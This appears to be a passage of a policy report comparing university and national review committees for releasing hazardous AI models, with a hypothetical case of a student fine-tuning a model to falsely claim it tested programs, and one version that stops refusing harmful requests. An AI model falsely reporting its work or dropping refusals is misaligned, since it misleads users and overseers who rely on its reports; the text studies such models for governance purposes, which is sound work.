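This is a good defence against needless secrecy. With it, readers of the 23 papers on hacking agents that never mentioned their missing code would have known why it was missing. But the committee meets only when someone wants to withhold something, so a researcher who sees no danger in a model, or doesn't care, can post it without review. To cover hazardous models, a university would have to add a rule that sends certain releases to the committee too. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs validation. A small trial tested the scoring system on published papers but did not test the committee.

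### Committees in China and Germany

China's rules come closest to a national mandate. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, they apply to AI research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. A university's committee must include experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. China's general rules on science ethics, translated in ETO AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, require at least seven members, some of them from other institutions.

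Under China's rules on AI ethics review, researchers submit their plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee has 30 days, or longer for complex cases, to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It normally checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or stop them. Projects on a government list also go to a separate group of experts, which has another 30 days. The rules contain no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws, such as China's cybersecurity law, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*.

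The committee considers six topics, including fairness, privacy and whether users can control the system. None of them mentions releasing weights. A committee could consider misuse when it compares a project's risks with its benefits, but it could also approve a model organism without discussing who will be able to download it.

Germany has more experience, though its committees only give advice. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) counts at least 122 committees that advise more than 300 research institutions on work others could misuse. Their remit covers any knowledge, product or technology that someone could use to harm people, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence, which would include hazardous models. Research is "of concern" if it could be misused directly and the damage could be significant.

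Four surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about one per committee in eight years. Committees gave a clearly negative opinion in nine of them. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of concern is rare in universities. But they report that the procedure isn't yet well established in many places, so some researchers with hazardous projects may never have approached a committee.

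### Proposals for AI agents and AI-enabled biology

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) suggests that funders and institutions could set conditions for AI agents with tools for biological design, chemistry, automated experiments or hacking. The agents would need testing before deployment, limits on their dangerous abilities, and audit logs comparable to those used in biosafety. A person would also have to authorise the release of any agent that can modify itself. The proposal doesn't specify who would review the test results or how a research group could appeal.

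*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists institutional dual-use review among its safeguards, but warns that human review "may become perfunctory". *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) proposes an international organisation that could require advance approval for high-risk AI research. This might work for a company building an unusually powerful system, but the organisation could hardly keep up with doctoral students who can fine-tune a model in an afternoon.

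*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes control over access as the most important safeguard for biological models. It cites an analysis that examined 57 leading biological AI tools in detail. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, and the analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. This suggests that developers were not restricting access according to a tool's hazard, which a release review would ask them to do.

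| Design | Trigger | Stage | Members | Powers | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | AI research, according to its risk group | Before work starts | At least seven, with AI expertise and one outsider | Similar to other university review committees | Needed, but not designed |
| Navaie | A group wants to withhold material | Before the group restricts it | Lead researcher, independent safety reviewer and outside expert | Approve or refuse the restriction | New committee, at least half of it new members |
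| China's rules | AI work that may pose ethical risks | Before work starts, then usually every year | At least seven, including experts in AI, ethics and law | Approve, change, reject, suspend or stop | To the same committee, within three working days |
| German committees | Research in any field that others could misuse | Usually before work starts | Chosen by each institution | Advice only | No binding decision to appeal |
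| Jimenez and colleagues | AI agents with hazardous tools | Before deployment | Not specified | Conditions set by funders or institutions | Not specified |

### An illustration: one student's deceptive model

In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student plans to fine-tune an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters to claim that it has tested computer programs when it hasn't, so that she can study whether auditors detect the false claims. She will make 12 versions on rented processors and has no grant. She intends to post everything when the paper is finished. Her university has a small committee on hazardous models that combines features of the designs above.

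**Registration.** Before training, she fills in a one-page form with the original model, the planned fault, the storage location and her plans for release. Jordan's design would require a longer application, and so would China's if the project appeared to pose an ethical risk. In Germany, she would have to recognise the danger and ask for advice. Navaie's code would not involve a committee yet, because the student doesn't want to withhold anything. A review tied to grants, like Stanford's, would not cover her.

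**Quick screening.** A staff member with training in machine learning reads the form in 15 minutes. The training won't give the model dangerous knowledge, and the student doesn't plan to remove its refusals, but a programmer who downloaded it in good faith could rely on untested software. The staff member lets the student start that day, on condition that she returns before releasing anything.

Jordan's committee would probably put the project in group 2, since users can correct the harm once they know about it, and the student would have to wait for approval. A more cautious committee might choose group 3 and involve the federal committee. In China, two members could use a simplified procedure if the risks were no greater than those of everyday life, but the full committee would review the case if they had any doubt or disagreed. The model would also do badly on the full committee's questions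 about transparency, although the purpose of the study is to examine its dishonesty.

**Storage.** The university gives the student space on an encrypted server that only she and her supervisor can open. She lists each checkpoint with its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. If a copy appears online, the university can compare hashes, though a compressed copy would have a different one. Jordan's form covers security, and China's rules call for logs and an emergency plan. A German committee could only recommend such measures. Navaie's code would have the student publish hashes so that outsiders could detect later changes to released files, but it has no rules for storing unreleased ones.

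In the fourth month, she notices that one of the 12 versions has also stopped refusing harmful requests, and she reports this the next day. China's rules require researchers to report such changes promptly. In Germany, Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences' Committee on Ethics in Security-Related Research (KEF) similarly tells researchers to apply for a review if a security problem emerges during a project. Jordan would have the committee's staff track changes to a project, but sets no deadline for reporting them.

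The committee allows the student to publish the paper, the test code and the recorded answers, after she removes the harmful answers. She may share the training data and 11 of the versions with people whose requests are manually approved, with a warning in each model's name. The version that no longer refuses stays on the server, where other researchers can test it under supervision. The committee will reconsider in six months.

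Jordan's committee could reach the same decision, because it would have reviewed the student's plans for sharing. It might also treat public release as deploying a system without a "kill switch", which requires federal review in Jordan's scheme. A German committee could object, but she could post all 12 versions anyway. Under Navaie's code, she could post them without asking anyone, unless she or a colleague decided to hold something back.

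**Appeal.** The student objects that other people have already published stripped versions of the same original. Three new reviewers test one and find it works as well as hers. They let her share the twelfth version on the same terms as the others, because the main remaining danger is the planted fault. In China, she would have had three working days to appeal to the same committee that had just refused her. Jordan warns that researchers grow frustrated and break the rules when they can't appeal, but she doesn't design an appeal procedure.

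None of the designs gives much help to an outsider who thinks the committee was too lenient. Navaie's procedure lets critics challenge only restrictions, and the Chinese appeals process is for applicants. Ostfalia accepts anonymous reports, but its committee doesn't have to investigate them.

### Delay, paperwork and the supply of reviewers

The most practical objection is that review would slow research down. A 30-day wait is long for a student who could train the model in an afternoon, and most AI projects pose no serious danger. Jordan acknowledges that existing committees have a reputation for rigid procedures that take up researchers' time and money.

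Quick screening addresses much of this objection. Suppose a department registers 200 projects a year. Screening each one for 15 minutes would take 50 hours. Sending ten of them to a three-person panel, with each member spending four hours per case, would add 120 hours, while sending all 200 would take 2,400. These times are guesses, but the saving depends mainly on how few projects need the panel. A wrong answer on the form could let a dangerous project through, so the university would need to check some of the cleared projects. Navaie proposes random checks of published materials for a similar reason. If a university checked one release in ten at random, a group with three releases would have about a 27% chance of at least one check.

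Finding reviewers is harder. In September 2019, the United States had 1,362 registered biosafety committees, according to Jordan. If every institution with one also set up a seven-member AI committee, the AI committees would need more than 9,500 members in total. Workloads may also grow, since existing review boards may have to handle many more research proposals written by AI, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026).

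Some companies, hospitals and government agencies already have boards that review algorithms. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who work with AI or data science, eight of them at organisations with such a board. Five of the boards relied on volunteers. Two of these had more volunteers than they needed, but another struggled to get timely work from people with other main jobs. Some larger boards assigned each review to three or four members. Three of the eight boards had no power to make decisions.

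These interviews show that organisations can staff such boards, but not that the boards prevent harm. Several boards hadn't decided how to measure their success, and one finance company used the absence of public failures, which could equally be due to luck. A university could get more reliable work from reviewers by making the job part of their paid duties, as three of the boards did. Smaller universities would do better to share reviewers than to compete for them.

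### Defining a hazardous model

One fair objection is that a committee may not be able to tell which models are hazardous. Chan and colleagues write that developers and policymakers have not agreed on which abilities of biological AI create the greatest risks. Their own risk tiers combine what a tool can do, who can get it and how serious the consequences could be. A protein design tool is a moderate risk on its own but a greater one if its user can also order DNA. They describe the tiers as a guide, not a validated scoring system.

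Test scores can't settle the question either. Chan and colleagues warn that simple statistical patterns can be enough to solve some biological tests, and that a good score on a written test may not predict success in a laboratory. A fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly as public models improved.

A committee could decide which projects need closer review without a perfect definition, by asking whether the project adds dangerous knowledge, whether it removes safeguards from a model close to the best available, and whether an innocent user could miss a harmful fault. Reviewers might still disagree about "close to the best available", so the committee should publish short, anonymous accounts of its decisions for researchers to compare with their own projects. The German definition's brevity is an advantage, but words like "significant" give little guidance to a student with a new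 kind of model.

### Academic freedom

A committee with the power to stop hazardous research could also use it to block research it dislikes. China's rules illustrate this concern because they include "public order" among the things a project might put at risk. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, describes the reviews as partly meant to ensure that AI doesn't undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". Universities elsewhere presumably wouldn't copy that aim, but a vague remit could still let a committee block a study that embarrassed a donor or an AI company.

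The German approach leaves the decision with the researcher. In a preface to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's report, the presidents of Germany's national academy of sciences and its main research funder insist that individual researchers remain responsible for what they do with a committee's advice. They also warn against giving the committees too many new tasks. This approach protects academic freedom well, but it doesn't stop a researcher who ignores good advice from releasing a hazardous model with a single upload.

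A better compromise would give the committee binding power over model files but no power to forbid a study or edit its conclusions. It could require a group to keep weights on a secure server, or refuse permission to post them. The policy would need an exception for methods and data as dangerous as the model. Navaie's signed reasons, public log and fresh appeal committee would make it harder to apply that exception too broadly. They would also make the reviewers answerable by name, which might discourage some people from serving.

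### Work that moves elsewhere

If universities become strict, a student could still upload a model from a private account, and hobbyists could carry on as before. More than 300 newly stripped models appear on Hugging Face each month, so a university committee can have little effect on the total supply, and it would be a mistake to justify a committee as a way to reduce it.

The objection is weaker for models that need scarce data or expertise. A hobbyist can remove the safeguards from a public model at home, but is less likely to have a virologist to choose the training data and check the results. Researchers also have reasons to follow a university's rules, such as their degree, funding and reputation. Moving abroad wouldn't always avoid review, since China requires it and Germany offers it. However, a group could find a country with no committee.

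When similar models are already public, that is a good reason to clear many projects quickly. The committee is still needed to check whether the claim is true, as the appeal panel did in the illustration. The argument also doesn't apply to a planted fault, which the public models don't have.

### Routes to adoption

Funders have the strongest means of getting universities to act, but no major funder appears to require a university committee for hazardous models. The United States has used funding conditions for biosafety since 1976, and Stanford has made ethics review a condition of its own AI grants. Under the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences, a university that proposes potentially dangerous work must name an official who certifies that its funding applications are truthful. A similar official for AI could keep the register of hazardous models and be a contact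 for students with concerns.

Navaie suggests that conferences could also make some of the code's requirements a condition of acceptance. This would cover projects without grants, but only after the models had been made. Navaie wants funders of safety research to spend 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute important claims. That money could pay for supervised access to restricted models, which universities would otherwise have to fund themselves.

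A university can also act alone. Voluntary committees have spread widely among German institutions, and they can fit local needs. At Hamburg, a central committee gives general advice while faculty commissions handle individual cases, according to the University of Hamburg's *Central Committee for Ethics in Security-Relevant Research (ZKEF)*. A similar arrangement would let computer scientists judge models without each faculty having to invent its own rules. However, voluntary committees with few cases lose their skills. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that institutions often have no way of keeping the expertise they gain.

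Extending the biosafety committee would avoid creating a new body. Virginia Tech did this for dual-use research in the life sciences, appointing its biosafety committee as the reviewer that federal policy required. UCLA instead has a separate review body for high-risk life sciences, which works with the biosafety committee and the export control office. Both arrangements concern biology, so either would need new members and probably new release procedures to review AI models. The separate body seems easier to adapt because it already deals with more than laboratory safety.

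Several universities could also share a panel. In Germany, 122 committees advise over 300 institutions, so some must already serve more than one. China's rules allow local authorities to set up service centres that review projects for universities without a suitable committee. A centre can't re-examine a project that it has reviewed itself. Universities that run a project together can accept one another's reviews. Because the rules are so new, it isn't yet clear whether the centres will review projects carefully or rush them.

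A shared panel would make the best use of scarce experts, but it would know little about how a particular laboratory stores its files. Each university would still need someone on site to register projects and check the servers. Reviewers from rival universities would also see unpublished work, so they would need to sign confidentiality agreements, as the July policy suggests for members of its review panels.
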